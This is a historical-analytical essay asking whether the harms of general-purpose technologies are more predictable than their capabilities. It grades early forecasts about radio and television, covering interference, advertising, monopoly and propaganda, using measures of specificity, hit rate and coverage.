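# Are the Harms of General-Purpose Technologies More Predictable than Their Capabilities?

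## What is being compared, and how a forecast is scored

Writers make two main kinds of forecast about a new technology. A capability forecast is a statement about what the technology will be able to do, by when or at what cost. A harm forecast is a statement that the technology will cause or worsen a named problem for people or society. Writers made both kinds in the early years of radio, television, computing and the internet, and they now make both about artificial intelligence (AI). Enough time has passed to check which kind did better for the four older technologies.

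The answer matters for anticipatory safety work, which is research, design or regulation aimed at a harm before it has occurred at scale. Forecasters disagree about which abilities AI systems will gain and when. If harms are just as hard to foresee, people who prepare early will spend much of their effort on the wrong dangers. This difficulty is central to the Collingridge dilemma, the claim that nobody can know a technology's harms until the technology has become hard to change. If harms are easier to foresee than capabilities, a regulator or a laboratory can choose which harms to address without first settling which abilities AI systems will gain.

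### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term "general-purpose technology" into economics with a paper that circulated from 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. They described a technology that has uses in many sectors, where its progress encourages invention in those sectors and their inventions encourage its progress. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar examined the idea historically and at length in a 2005 book. Their later review of the field, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, lists six characteristics. Such a technology develops together with the technologies that support it, makes other inventions possible, and usually helps to transform economic, social and political life. It also has many applications and no close substitute, and it starts out crude. In short, a general-purpose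 technology is one that much of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions.

The boundary between general-purpose technologies and others is loose, and defenders of the concept admit that the difference is "a matter of degree". Mokyr (2006), reviewing the 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, asked why ships and printing presses qualify while the screw, which goes into almost any mechanical device, does not. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the requirement that a general-purpose technology have no close substitute, because even electricity had to compete with gas for household customers in the 1930s.

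Computing and the internet count as general-purpose technologies under any of these definitions, but radio and television often do not. The historical examples in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) include digital technology and the internet but not radio or television, and Bekar and colleagues mention radios and television sets only as products that electricity made possible. Broadcasting has one main use, which is to carry sound or pictures to an audience, and few industries build it into their own production as they do electric motors or microchips. It could still qualify on a generous reading, since Bekar and colleagues accept the printing press, which also has a single generic use. But Mokyr objects that a press only reproduces information, which is also true of a transmitter. Radio and television therefore serve here as comparison cases. If people foresaw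 the harms of broadcasting as well as they foresaw those of computing, generality cannot be what made the harms foreseeable.

Economists who study these technologies argue that their capabilities are hard to predict. According to Bekar and colleagues, the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and its rise, like the internet's, came as a surprise. They think the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology, however, was plain early on. Carlaw and Lipsey name eight sources of uncertainty in *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with Co-Existing GPTs*, a mathematical model of economic growth. These include when the next such technology will arrive, how productive it will become over its lifetime, how well it will work with others already in use, and when a successor will begin to displace it. Firms in the model cannot foresee any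 of this, so they choose between an old technology and a new one by comparing how productive each is now. All eight uncertainties concern discovery, performance or replacement, and none concerns harm, so the economics supports the claim that capabilities are hard to predict but leaves open whether harms are easier.

### Capability, use, effect and harm

Two steps, a use and an effect, usually come between a capability and a harm. With computerised records, the capability is that a machine can store and search millions of files cheaply. A use is that lenders pool their customers' payment histories. One effect is that a bank can decide within minutes whether to lend to a stranger a thousand miles away. An effect forecast is a statement about any such social consequence, good or bad. A harm is that the bank turns the stranger down because the file contains somebody else's debts. Somebody might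 foresee the capability but not the use, or foresee the use and be wrong about the capability.

People often don't separate these steps in everyday talk. In *The Technology and the Society*, first published in 1974, the critic Raymond Williams (2016) observed that people are so used to remarks such as "television has altered our world" that they can fail to notice what the remarks specifically mean. This one could refer to the picture tube, evening habits or elections, and the speaker doesn't have to specify which.

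A harm can be easier to foresee than the capability that leads to it, even though the harm comes later in the chain, because several capabilities can lead to the same harm. Suppose that ten different capabilities would each be enough to make a certain kind of fraud common, that each has a 20% chance of arriving, and that the chances are independent. The probability that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident about the fraud even though each capability is unlikely to arrive. Technologies that rest on the same components tend to arrive or fail together, however, which lowers this probability. The forecaster also couldn't be confident about which capability would lead to the fraud.

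### Four levels of specificity

Specificity is how much a forecast commits itself to. At the lowest level it names only a class of outcome, and each higher level adds a commitment. The lending example, in invented wording, runs through all four:

| Level | What the forecast adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class of outcome | Computerised records will lead lenders to treat people unfairly. |
| 2 | Mechanism | They will do so because pooled files will attach one person's debts to another. |
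| 3 | Severity | At least one loan applicant in a hundred will meet a wrongful refusal this way each year. |
| 4 | Date | The rate will reach that level by 1980. |

Adding detail to a forecast can't raise the probability that the whole forecast comes true, because every part must be right. Suppose a forecast has an 80% chance of getting the class of outcome right. If it does, it has a 50% chance of also getting the mechanism right. If both are right, it has a 40% chance of getting the severity right, and if all three are right, a 30% chance of getting the date right. Multiplying down the table gives 80%, 40%, 16% and just under 5%. The same forecaster, with the same understanding of lending and computers, would probably be right if scored at level 1 and almost certainly wrong if scored at level 4.

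Capability forecasts have the same four levels: the kind of task, the technical route, the performance or cost, and the date. Comparing a harm forecast with a capability forecast is fair only when both are at the same level. Someone who predicts that machines will make people lonely takes far less risk of being wrong than someone who predicts that machines will translate Russian at a given price within five years.

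Some levels also matter more than others for safety work. Nobody can design a safeguard against "unfairness", but a lender who knows the mechanism can require that a file match an applicant's name, birth date and address before using it. That check works whether the problem arises in 1975 or 1990. For many precautions, a harm forecast with a correct mechanism and no date is therefore good enough, though a government deciding which precautions to fund first would also want the severity and date.

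### Hit rate and coverage

Two fractions measure how well a body of forecasts did.

Hit rate = forecasts that came true ÷ all forecasts made

Coverage = outcomes that occurred and that somebody had forecast ÷ all outcomes that occurred

Computer scientists call the same pair precision and recall. In an invented example, writers forecast 40 distinct harms from a technology. Of these, 12 occur, and 15 harms occur in all. The writers also forecast 20 capabilities, of which 10 arrive, while 25 capabilities turn out to have mattered.

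| | Forecast | Came true | Occurred in all | Hit rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 40 | 12 | 15 | 12/40 = 30% | 12/15 = 80% |
| Capabilities | 20 | 10 | 25 | 10/20 = 50% | 10/25 = 40% |

Forecasts of harms have higher coverage than forecasts of capabilities but a lower hit rate, so whether harms are "more predictable" depends on which fraction one cares about. People can easily disagree because they are using different measures. A historian who starts from the harms that happened and looks for someone who predicted them will measure coverage and be impressed, while a sceptic who starts from old warnings and looks for the disasters will measure hit rate and be unimpressed.

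For someone deciding what to prepare for, a low hit rate means wasted effort and low coverage means surprises. A government that had prepared for all 40 harms would have prepared needlessly for 28 of them and been surprised by only three others. If each preparation costs *c* and fully averts a loss of *L* when the harm arrives, preparing for the whole list costs 40*c* and saves 12*L*, so it is worthwhile when *L* is more than 40/12, or about 3.3, times *c*. This threshold is one divided by the hit rate, so a 30% hit rate is tolerable when precautions cost much less than the harm, but poor when they cost nearly as much. Real precautions rarely avert the whole loss, which raises the threshold.

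Either fraction is easy to inflate on its own. Forecasters can reach high coverage by listing every harm they can imagine, or a high hit rate by forecasting only what is nearly certain.

The counting also involves judgement. If five writers predict the same harm, it should count as one forecast, or the most fashionable fear will dominate the hit rate. Coverage is harder to measure, because someone has to list in hindsight the harms that occurred. Someone who has just read the old warnings will recognise the harms they describe and may overlook those that nobody described, which makes coverage look better than it was.

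### Three distortions

**Vague forecasts are easy to fulfil.** Each added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true, and a deadline sets a date by which it can fail. A forecast that computers will do a certain task by 1970 fails if they haven't done it by the end of that year, but the author of a forecast that computers will erode privacy can always answer that the erosion is still to come. If harm forecasts have deadlines less often than capability forecasts do, that alone will make their hit rate look better. The remedy is to record how specific each forecast was next to its outcome.

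**A warning can turn out false because people acted on it and prevented the harm.** *The Future Is Ours*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, credits pessimistic predictions with prompting the repair of Y2K, a fault that could make software that stored years as two digits misread the year 2000. Yet the article's list of experts' errors includes a 1999 warning by Leon Kappelman that Y2K endangered billing and payroll programs, so it counts Y2K warnings as both a success and an error.

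For this reason, a forecast harm that did not occur counts as a false alarm unless action against it explains why. In the invented example, 28 harms did not occur. If action prevented five of them, only 23 were false alarms. Leaving the five out gives a hit rate of 12/35, or 34%, while counting them as correct gives 17/40, or 43%. Anyone who issued a warning has a reason to prefer the second method, but it requires evidence of what happened where nobody acted. For Y2K, that evidence would come from the systems that went unrepaired.

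**Remembered forecasts are a biased sample.** People repeat old predictions that were strikingly wrong or strikingly right, and forget most of the rest. The bias also differs between forecasts of capabilities and forecasts of harms. Of the fifteen quotations that *The Future Is Ours* presents as errors, only two predict serious trouble: Kappelman's, and a 1995 forecast by the engineer Bob Metcalfe that the internet would collapse the following year. Most of the others come from experts who doubted that something would work or that anyone would want it. A reader who relied on such lists would conclude that experts are very bad at forecasting capabilities, and would learn almost nothing about their record on harms. Collections of old alarms about new media have the opposite bias.

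### Two quotations that do not check out

Some of the best-known quotations in these lists may also not be genuine. One is "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers", which *The Future Is Ours* and Scientific American's *Use It Better* both attribute to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, in 1943. The IEEE Computer Society's short biography, *Thomas J. Watson, Sr*, calls it "probably apocryphal". Bott (2005), in *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reports that Kevin Maney, a journalist who wrote a book about Watson, also doubts it. Maney found only one of about half a dozen such industry quotations to be genuine.

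In *Did I.B.M. Really See a World Market "For About Five Computers"?*, Fred Shapiro, the editor of the Yale Book of Quotations, could trace the remark no further back than a 1981 book of mistaken predictions. IBM's explanation, which Shapiro reproduces, is that somebody garbled what Watson's son told stockholders in April 1953. The company had taken the plans for a single model, the IBM 701, to some 20 organisations, expecting orders for five machines, and received orders for 18. That was a real forecast and it was wrong, but it concerned the sales of one product on one trip. Even the legendary version is a forecast of use rather than of what a computer could do.

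The other is a memo of 1876 in which the telegraph company Western Union supposedly dismissed Alexander Graham Bell's telephone as having "too many shortcomings" to be a serious means of communication. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which draws on research by Phil Lapsley, found no trace of the memo in newspapers from 1876 to 1900 or in any document up to 1950. In 1968 an engineering journal printed a longer text by Richard Levine, who later explained that he had combined two versions that circulated among engineers around Boston. Chauncey Depew, whom the story usually names as Western Union's president, was a railway lawyer who joined the company's board only in 1881.

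Bell's side and Western Union did have some dealings, but the details are uncertain. Letters by Bell's backer, Gardiner Hubbard, suggest that talks ran from October 1876 to December 1877. Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, reports that the letterbooks of Western Union's executives mention no talks before February 1878. William Orton, the company's actual president, does seem to have called the telephone a "toy". Hochfelder cites an 1884 book for the remark, and Depew recalled the same word in a 1924 memoir. Wondermark attributes the refusal to Orton's hatred of Hubbard, but Hochfelder found from Hubbard's papers that the two men were on friendly terms and occasionally met socially, and that Orton once invited Hubbard home to dinner.

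Orton's company meanwhile bought rival telephone patents and hired Thomas Edison to build a better instrument, which suggests it did not think the device worthless. Hubbard himself wrote in January 1878 that he doubted anyone could make a valuable instrument under Bell's patents of 1876. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* calls the refusal a blunder, but attributes it to Orton's clear view of the world in 1876. A scorer who relied on the memo would record a confident failure to foresee a capability, but the evidence suggests the company disparaged a competitor's product while trying to develop its own.

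The surest way to avoid such material is to take a complete set of forecasts published at the time and grade every one, as several studies since the 1970s have tried to do. Where no complete set exists, a forecast should count only if it appears in a dated document from the time.

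## Radio: what was forecast and what happened, 1900–1940

### A telegraph that anyone could overhear

The Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi brought his wireless apparatus to London in 1896 and presented it as a telegraph that would carry Morse code from one sender to one receiver. Public broadcasting began only after the First World War. In *War, Wireless, and Empire*, Satia (2010) searched British newspapers and technical journals up to 1903 and found that no one seemed interested in making radio a mass medium. Satia argues that because Britain was fighting a war in South Africa and wanted closer ties with its colonies, Marconi could win public support by sending messages over very long distances, even though his equipment was better suited to broadcasting.

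Wireless signals spread in all directions, which engineers treated as a defect. The physicist Oliver Lodge conceded in 1898 that people might sometimes want to "shout to the world", for example to distribute political speeches to newspapers. Writers in the Electrician, a trade journal, saw almost no use for such broadcasts. The attitude lasted for years, and in March 1910, according to the San Francisco Call's *With Wireless Twists Tail of Powers That Be* (1910), the US Navy and a congressional committee joined forces against an inventor named McCarthy, who was sending ragtime over a wireless telephone.

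Marconi's critics wanted him to tune his equipment so that a receiver would respond to one wavelength and ignore the rest. He promised that tuning would also keep messages private. In *Marconi and Wireless Telegraphy*, an interview Garrett published in December 1899, he said a news agency could send reports to its subscribers within a hundred miles and nobody else could receive them. This forecast was wrong, because anyone can tune a receiver to the same wavelength. Tuning didn't prevent deliberate interference either. In June 1903 the magician and inventor Nevil Maskelyne disrupted a demonstration of Marconi's system at the Royal Institution by transmitting insults from a nearby theatre.

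Marconi's critics were wrong about radio's range. In December 1901 he reported hearing, in Newfoundland, the Morse letter S sent from Cornwall, although many scientists had believed that the waves travelled in straight lines and would miss any receiver beyond the horizon.

### Marconi on cables, power and peace

Marconi made much larger claims in an interview that Narodny published as *Marconi's Plans for the World* (1912). He said wireless would make the world's telegraph cables useless, because he could send a word across the Atlantic for two or three cents when the cable companies charged 25. But the cable companies cut their prices and kept wireless from replacing them for three decades, as Satia recounts.

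Marconi also forecast that "within the next two generations" people would have wireless power, heating and light, and wireless fertilising of fields. He expected governments to own the power stations and a "semi-socialistic state" to follow. None of this had happened by the 1970s. He also said, 22 months before the First World War began, that wireless would make war "impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". He didn't explain how, and in the same interview he mentioned that the new waves might have military uses.

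Marconi's later forecasts were less hopeful about war. In April 1931 he envisaged squadrons of pilotless bombers, according to *Wireless Wizard*, a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. In 1933 newspapers credited him with a "death ray", and he replied in Popular Wireless' *The Death Ray* that his new transmitter had a heating effect only for a yard or so in front of the aerial.

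A list he gave in 1936, also in Papers Past, is easier to grade because it has a deadline. He thought five developments likely within 20 or 30 years: facsimile telegrams in the sender's handwriting, television as popular as radio then was, wireless power, the cure of disease by wireless rays, and directed waves. He was right about television, which was in most American homes by 1966, and about directed waves, which by then carried telephone calls and had made radar possible. He was partly right about facsimile, since the machines existed but had few private users. He was wrong about wireless power and the cure of disease by radio.

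### Sarnoff's music box

The best-known forecast of broadcasting is a memo by David Sarnoff, who worked for Marconi's American company and later ran its successor, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). The memo, reprinted on the website Early Radio History, proposes a "Radio Music Box" that would receive music, lectures and baseball scores from a transmitter 25 to 50 miles away. Sarnoff thought each set might sell for $75, which would bring in $75 million if one million of the country's 15 million families bought one.

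Sarnoff dated the memo to 1915, and a 1938 history of radio dated it to 1916, but no copy from either year survives. Haskins, in *Radio Music Box Memo*, summarises two articles by the historian Louise Benjamin, who found nearly the same text in a report Sarnoff wrote in January 1920. Benjamin also found a short note of 8 November 1916 in which Sarnoff reminded his superior, Edward Nally, of a "music box scheme" they had discussed. Nally replied the next day that the company should "at once take steps to protect our interests", although PBS's *About Sarnoff* says he quickly rejected the idea. Sarnoff therefore had the idea by 1916, but the numbers can be safely dated only to 1920.

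The memo was mainly a forecast of use. Sarnoff wrote that engineers had already solved "in principle" the problem of transmitting music, and in late 1916 the inventor Lee de Forest was broadcasting daily from the Bronx, in Sarnoff's own city. Sarnoff was right about the use but much too cautious about demand. Pierri, writing for a College of New Jersey website on Sarnoff, reports that RCA alone sold $83.5 million of radios in its first three years in the market. By 1935 more than 21 million American homes had a set. Sarnoff was also wrong about who would pay for the programmes. He expected set sales to cover the cost, but an RCA committee later concluded that the company could not pay for broadcasting without advertising.

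### Interference and the Radio Acts

The Electrician saw no use for broadcasting but correctly predicted its first serious harm. In 1898 and 1899 it complained that scattered signals would do "positive mischief" by interrupting other stations nearby, and by 1900 Marconi's own stations were interfering with one another. The harm came from the way the signals spread, so a forecaster could predict it even while misjudging what people would use radio for.

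American officials soon had the same trouble. Howeth (1963) notes in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that people had called for regulation since the turn of the century, and that stations multiplied without any rules in 1902 and 1903. In 1906, interference around Boston forced the Navy to deliver messages by torpedo boat to President Theodore Roosevelt, who was aboard a ship off Cape Cod. Roosevelt then asked an admiral for recommendations on controlling radio, according to a chapter of the Navy's history on Early Radio History. But companies and amateurs opposed new laws, and Howeth writes that Congress sympathised with them.

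Meanwhile the interference was putting ships at risk:

- In January 1909 a revenue cutter's captain complained in the Christian Science Monitor's *Captain Says Amateurs Interfere With Wireless* (1909) that amateurs had constantly interrupted his search for the damaged steamship Republic. He had received four different positions for it.
- In March 1909 rescue boats searched all night off Newport for a ship that did not exist. The Christian Science Monitor's *Wireless Amateurs Send Fake Messages of Wreck* (1909) reported that amateurs had sent the distress calls.
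- In September 1910 a passenger ship with 300 people aboard broke down on Lake Erie. A rival company's station deliberately jammed its calls with an "interference machine", according to the Society of Wireless Pioneers (2022).
- In early 1912 amateurs delayed a distress message from a Navy destroyer by more than an hour, as Electrician and Mechanic's *Navy to War on Wireless Novices* (1912) reported.

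The Titanic sank in April 1912. Marconi then called for stricter laws on amateurs and for two wireless operators on every ship crossing the Atlantic, according to GG Archives' *Marconi & the Titanic*. About 13 years after the warnings in the *Electrician*, Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, which required stations to hold a federal licence.

Interference returned when broadcasting began. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, opened a conference on radio in Washington in February 1922. He said more than 600,000 people owned receivers, up from fewer than 50,000 a year earlier, and that sets would probably become "almost universal in the American home". Wilhelm (1922) reports in *Wanted* that everyone there agreed "the air is in a mess". The delegates proposed separate wavelengths for each service, limits on power and minimum distances between stations that shared a wavelength. They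 also asked Congress to give Hoover enough legal authority to enforce such rules.

Congress took another five years to act. The Radio Act of February 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission, which granted licences according to "public interest, necessity, or convenience" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2023).

### Advertising and monopoly

Hoover told the same conference that it was "inconceivable" to let radio be "drowned in advertising chatter", as Radio Survivor quotes him. The delegates agreed, and Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922) records their recommendation that direct advertising be "absolutely prohibited" and that a sponsor get no more than a mention of its name. Their main stated reason was that advertising would take up scarce wavelengths. But they allowed stations to sell airtime under observation.

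The ban never became law, and advertising came to pay for American radio. Dempsey reports in *The American System* that some stations eventually carried up to 22 minutes of commercials an hour. Hoover was right about the kind of outcome, but he didn't say how much advertising would count as drowning, so we can't judge whether he was right about its severity.

People feared monopoly before broadcasting began. In 1919 Marconi's American company, which had a British parent, sought exclusive rights to the best transatlantic transmitter, which General Electric made. The US Navy objected that a foreign company would then control radio between America and Europe. According to Haskins, the British parent sold its stake to General Electric under this pressure, and General Electric formed RCA. The Navy's action explains why the foreign monopoly did not occur, so the warning does not count as a false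 alarm.

RCA, General Electric and the telephone company AT&T then pooled their radio patents. Hoover later recalled in American Heritage that he had called the 1922 conference partly because he foresaw a monopoly "of enormous financial value". This is only his recollection, but AT&T formally requested a monopoly on broadcasting that year, according to W2PA's *Broadcast Boundaries*. It did not get one, and in a 1926 deal with the other companies it agreed to give up owning stations for eight years in return for sole control of the lines that connected stations into networks. Hoover's fear was partly borne out, because AT&T controlled lines that every network needed, although no single company owned broadcasting.

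### Ogburn's 150 effects

The American sociologist William Ogburn made the most systematic early attempt to list radio's effects on society. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) describes his method. Ogburn began with an invention's uses, which appear as soon as people adopt it, and then looked for its effects, which appear later and depend on how many people use it. For example, one car on a street has no social effect, but tens of thousands of cars at a crossroads cause accidents and lead to demands for safety measures. Each effect can cause further "derivative" effects, often in institutions such as the family or government.

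Ogburn's entries for radio can be arranged into such a chain. Candidates give speeches by radio and reach larger audiences, so mass meetings matter less, and fewer party leaders need to go out and speak.

Ogburn thought that an invention's influence weakens along a chain of effects, because other causes contribute at each step. In his example, an invention is one of four causes of a first change, and that change is one of six causes of a second. He put the invention's share of the second change at one in ten, though multiplying equal shares would give one in 24. With either figure, a forecaster who knows everything about an invention still knows little about its distant effects. Ogburn's colleague S. Colum Gilfillan added that an invention's effect is only the difference between what people did with it and what they would have done without it.

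Ogburn and Gilfillan published 150 effects of radio in the President's Research Committee on Social Trends' *Recent Social Trends in the United States* (1933). Most entries describe changes that had already begun, so grading them tests whether the authors noticed what would last more than whether they could foresee it. Ogburn turned to forecasting proper in a government report of 1937. Taking every fifteenth entry gives a sample that nobody chose for its success:

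| Entry | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 15. More good music in rural areas | Benefit | Lasted |
| 30. Safer aircraft landings, including blind landing | Benefit | Lasted; instrument landing became routine |
| 45. Reform movements use broadcasting | Neutral | Lasted, but too vague to fail |
| 60. Small newspapers by facsimile, "an experiment yet" | Benefit | Failed to become a mass product |
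| 75. Agencies for travelling lecturers lose business | Harm | Had already happened |
| 90. New provision for dancing lessons | Benefit | Unclear |
| 105. Limited wavelengths encourage international agreements | Neutral | Lasted |
| 120. Other industries use the vacuum tube | Benefit | Lasted; early electronic computers used it |
| 135. Homes and dormitories restrict late listening | Harm | Unclear |
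| 150. Young people build their own sets | Benefit | Lasted as a hobby |

Seven of the ten held up, one failed and two are unclear. Two of the ten (20%) are harms. Of all 150 entries on the list, 18 (12%) clearly name a loss or a problem, and six of those are costs or lost business for other trades, such as phonograph makers. Including seven doubtful entries, such as the discouragement of dialects, raises the share to 17%. Even so, Education by Radio (1933), a periodical for educators, described the list as 150 ways radio had contributed to the nation's progress.

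The list covers serious harms poorly. Monopoly is missing, and interference appears only indirectly, in an entry about the need for regulation. Propaganda gets one line: "Rumours and propaganda on nationalism have been spread." The other entries on politics are mostly positive. Ogburn and Gilfillan thought radio made campaign speeches "more logical and cogent" and weakened appeals to local prejudice.

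### Propaganda, children and attention

Politicians were already testing that view. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt gave the first of his "fireside chats", in which he explained his policies directly to listeners. The Nazi government, which had come to power that January, took control of German broadcasting the same year and promoted a cheap "people's receiver" so that more Germans would hear its speeches. *Radio Research 1942-1943* describes how, during the Second World War, the US government ran its own Radio Bureau and analysts in England monitored German domestic broadcasts.

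In 1935, the psychologists Hadley Cantril and Gordon Allport published *The Psychology of Radio*, the first book-length study of radio's effects on the mind. They wrote it for the public as well as for specialists (Pandora, 1998, *Mapping the New Mental World Created by Radio*). The opening chapter called radio "an agency of incalculable power for controlling the actions of men". Cantril and Allport expected that people in every country would soon be able to listen at the same time to "the persuasions or commands of some wizard" in a central studio.

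Their first piece of evidence points the other way. An evangelist preached to a full hall in Boston while an overflow audience listened through a loudspeaker in a hall below. When he asked everyone who was glad he was in town to raise a hand, nearly 1,500 people upstairs did, but only two downstairs. The collection upstairs brought in silver and banknotes, while the one downstairs brought in mostly small change, and nobody downstairs seemed to join the converts. This suggests that a voice alone moves a crowd much less than a speaker who is present. But the people downstairs may have been less keen to begin with, and most radio listeners sit at home instead of among strangers. Observing one evening also cannot show the effect of years of broadcasts under a government monopoly.

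The book's five controlled studies dealt with narrower questions. Cantril and Allport tested whether listeners could judge personality from a voice, how they rated male and female speakers, how a live lecturer compared with a loudspeaker, how listening compared with reading, and which sentence length and speaking speed worked best. These studies bear on comprehension, attention and memory. Although the two psychologists feared that radio could be used for mass control, none of the studies examined political propaganda or lasting harm to children.

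Warnings about children and attention were vaguer still. Cantril and Allport asked why people listened "for hours on end" and how much they remembered, but these were questions, not forecasts. Most of the effects on children that Ogburn and Gilfillan listed were good, such as school broadcasts and a smaller gap between children and their parents. Their clearest entry about attention was about drivers. Some places had banned car radios for safety, but car radios became normal anyway. Later researchers found that similar worries about children recur with each new medium.

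### The forecasts compared

Engineers foresaw interference in 1898, and a writer in The Times warned in 1899 that undirected signals could endanger an army that used them. Both harms arise because radio signals spread in all directions, whatever people use them for. Warnings about advertising, a broadcasting monopoly and mass propaganda came in 1922 or later, when the public was already listening. Those harms depended on broadcasting to the public, a use that almost nobody had expected.

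The table uses the same specificity scale as before, from 1 (only a class of outcome) to 4 (a date as well). Histories of regulation tend to preserve the warnings that led to laws, so the table probably overstates the hit rate for harms.

| Year and author | Capability or harm | How specific | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898–99, writers in the Electrician | Harm: stray signals will disrupt other stations | 2 | True by 1900 |
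| 1899, a writer in The Times | Harm: undirected signals will endanger armies | 2 | True; both sides intercepted messages in the First World War |
| 1899, Marconi | Capability: tuning will keep messages private | 2 | False |
| 1912, Marconi | Capability: wireless at two or three cents a word will make cables useless | 3 | False; cable companies cut their prices |
| 1912, Marconi | Capability: wireless power, heat and light within two generations | 4 | False |
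| 1912, Marconi | Neither (a social benefit): war will become impossible | 1 | False within two years |
| 1916–20, Sarnoff | Capability: a $75 home receiver, with a million buyers | 3 | Right about the use, too low on demand, wrong about funding |
| 1919, US Navy | Harm: a foreign monopoly of transatlantic radio | 2 | Averted by the sale to General Electric |
| 1922, Hoover | Capability: receivers in almost every American home | 3 | Came true gradually; over 21 million homes by 1935 |
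| 1922, Hoover | Harm: advertising will drown programmes | 1 | Advertising came to dominate funding; severity not gradable |
| 1922, Hoover (recalled later) | Harm: a monopoly of broadcasting | 1 | Partly true; AT&T controlled the network lines |
| 1933, Ogburn and Gilfillan | Harm: nationalist propaganda | 1 | True, but already under way |
| 1933, newspapers | Harm: Marconi's "death ray" | 2 | False alarm |
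| 1935, Cantril and Allport | Harm: control of people's actions on a huge scale | 1 | Partly true; governments used radio for propaganda, but control was far from total |
| 1936, Marconi | Capability: five developments within 20 to 30 years | 4 | Two true, one partly true, two false |

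## Television: what was forecast and what happened, 1912–1960

### Gilfillan's home theatre

S. Colum Gilfillan, who later helped William Ogburn list radio's effects, described television in *The Future Home Theater* (1912), eight years before regular radio broadcasting began in America. He expected two devices. One would send moving pictures and sound over telephone wires from a central stage to millions of homes. The other would combine a film projector with a phonograph and play recordings borrowed from a public library. A household could also telephone the library to have a recording played over the wire.

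Gilfillan imagined that a family on an evening in 1930 might choose from a programme that included a Tchaikovsky symphony, *Antony and Cleopatra*, a lecture on new finds at Herculaneum, live views of Los Angeles, a baseball game and a speech by a presidential candidate. The picture would appear on the wall in natural colour and three dimensions.

Gilfillan was right about what people would eventually be able to do, but mostly wrong about how they would do it. Live plays, ball games and candidates did reach the home, but stations broadcast them by radio, so viewers could watch only what a few local stations were showing. Colour sets became common only in the late 1960s, and three-dimensional television never did. Families could play recorded films at home once video cassettes spread in the late 1970s, and could call up almost any film over a wire only in the internet era.

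Gilfillan was also wrong to expect the electric version in most homes within twenty years, by 1932. Most American homes did not have a television until about 1954. He called the home theatre "a thing invented twice over" because both devices already existed in crude form. The Russian physicist Boris Rosing and others had sent moving images by wire, and some cinemas were already using the combined projector and phonograph. He thought the chief obstacles were human, such as training playwrights and building up companies, but engineers needed about two more decades to produce a picture worth watching.

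Gilfillan named few harms, and he welcomed some of them. Theatres, cinemas and orchestras would "almost all go", and bad and mediocre performers would lose their work to the best. Television did take much of the cinema's audience, but most orchestras and many theatres and cinemas survived. He predicted that the moral tone would be "excellent" because families would watch together, a few large producers would be easy to supervise, and a censorship board would have legal power to ban programmes. Three networks came to dominate American television, and they courted families. But no such board ever existed, and by 1954 a Senate subcommittee was holding hearings on whether crime programmes made children delinquent.

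Gilfillan asked what would happen to politics when a candidate had to appeal directly to every voter, with his face and normal voice on show, and whether representative government would survive. He correctly identified in the first question how campaigns would change, as Dwight Eisenhower's television advertisements in 1952 and the Kennedy–Nixon debates in 1960 showed. Representative government survived, but this isn't a failed forecast because he had only asked whether it would.

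### Experts who doubted it

Several people who knew far more about television than Gilfillan are remembered for dismissing it. A 2005 book by Janna Quitney Anderson, excerpted by Elon University, quotes the radio pioneer Lee de Forest as saying of television in 1926 that "commercially and financially I consider it to be an impossibility". It also quotes the Scottish inventor John Logie Baird, who supposedly told Americans on a visit in 1931 that there was "no hope" for television that relied on cathode ray tubes. The cathode ray tube, which draws a picture with a beam of electrons, became the standard television screen for the rest of the century.

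The excerpt cites no original publication for either remark, so both are weaker evidence than a dated document would be. If the remarks are genuine, De Forest and Baird made different kinds of error. De Forest accepted in the same passage that television might be technically feasible and doubted only that it would make money. Baird was wrong about which technology television would use, and he had a stake in the question because his own system scanned pictures mechanically. By 1940, according to the same page, he was calling cathode ray tubes the most important items in a receiver.

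Two other quotations on the page resemble de Forest's. In 1939 a New York Times reviewer supposedly wrote that the average American family didn't have time to sit and watch a screen, and in 1946 the film producer Darryl Zanuck supposedly predicted that people would soon tire of "staring at a plywood box". Neither remark is a claim that television wouldn't work. Three of these four doubters misjudged what people would want.

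Others in the industry were more careful. A CBS director predicted in January 1937 that television would not be feasible for a long time, according to *January 1937* (2025), a blog post on the period's newspaper coverage. In an interview that July, reprinted in *July 1937* (2025) on the same blog, David Sarnoff of RCA said there would be no commercial sets that year. Asked when there would be, he replied "I don't know" and added that he knew of nobody who did. Commercial broadcasting began on 1 July 1941. Both engineering problems and disagreement over standards delayed it. *The Great Television Race* (Udelson, 1982) explains that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated broadcasting, would not authorise commercial television until manufacturers agreed on common standards. The industry stayed divided until 1940, when the FCC suggested a new committee to draft standards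 that most manufacturers could accept.

### The federal study of 1937

Two days after Sarnoff's interview appeared, newspapers reported that a federal committee had found television relatively imminent. The finding came from *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a study that Ogburn directed. Time's *Whither Technology?* reported that the study ran to 450,000 words and that President Franklin Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise. Inouye and Süsskind (1977) call the study "the first modern technology assessment" in *"Technological trends and national policy," 1937*.

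The study named thirteen inventions that planners should examine at once. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary, lists them:

- **Spread widely over the next few decades:** the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber and television.
- **Found a limited or much later market:** prefabricated houses, the automobile trailer and facsimile transmission.
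- **Stayed marginal in the United States:** petrol made from coal, aircraft that could climb and land steeply, and "tray agriculture", which means growing crops in trays of nutrients.

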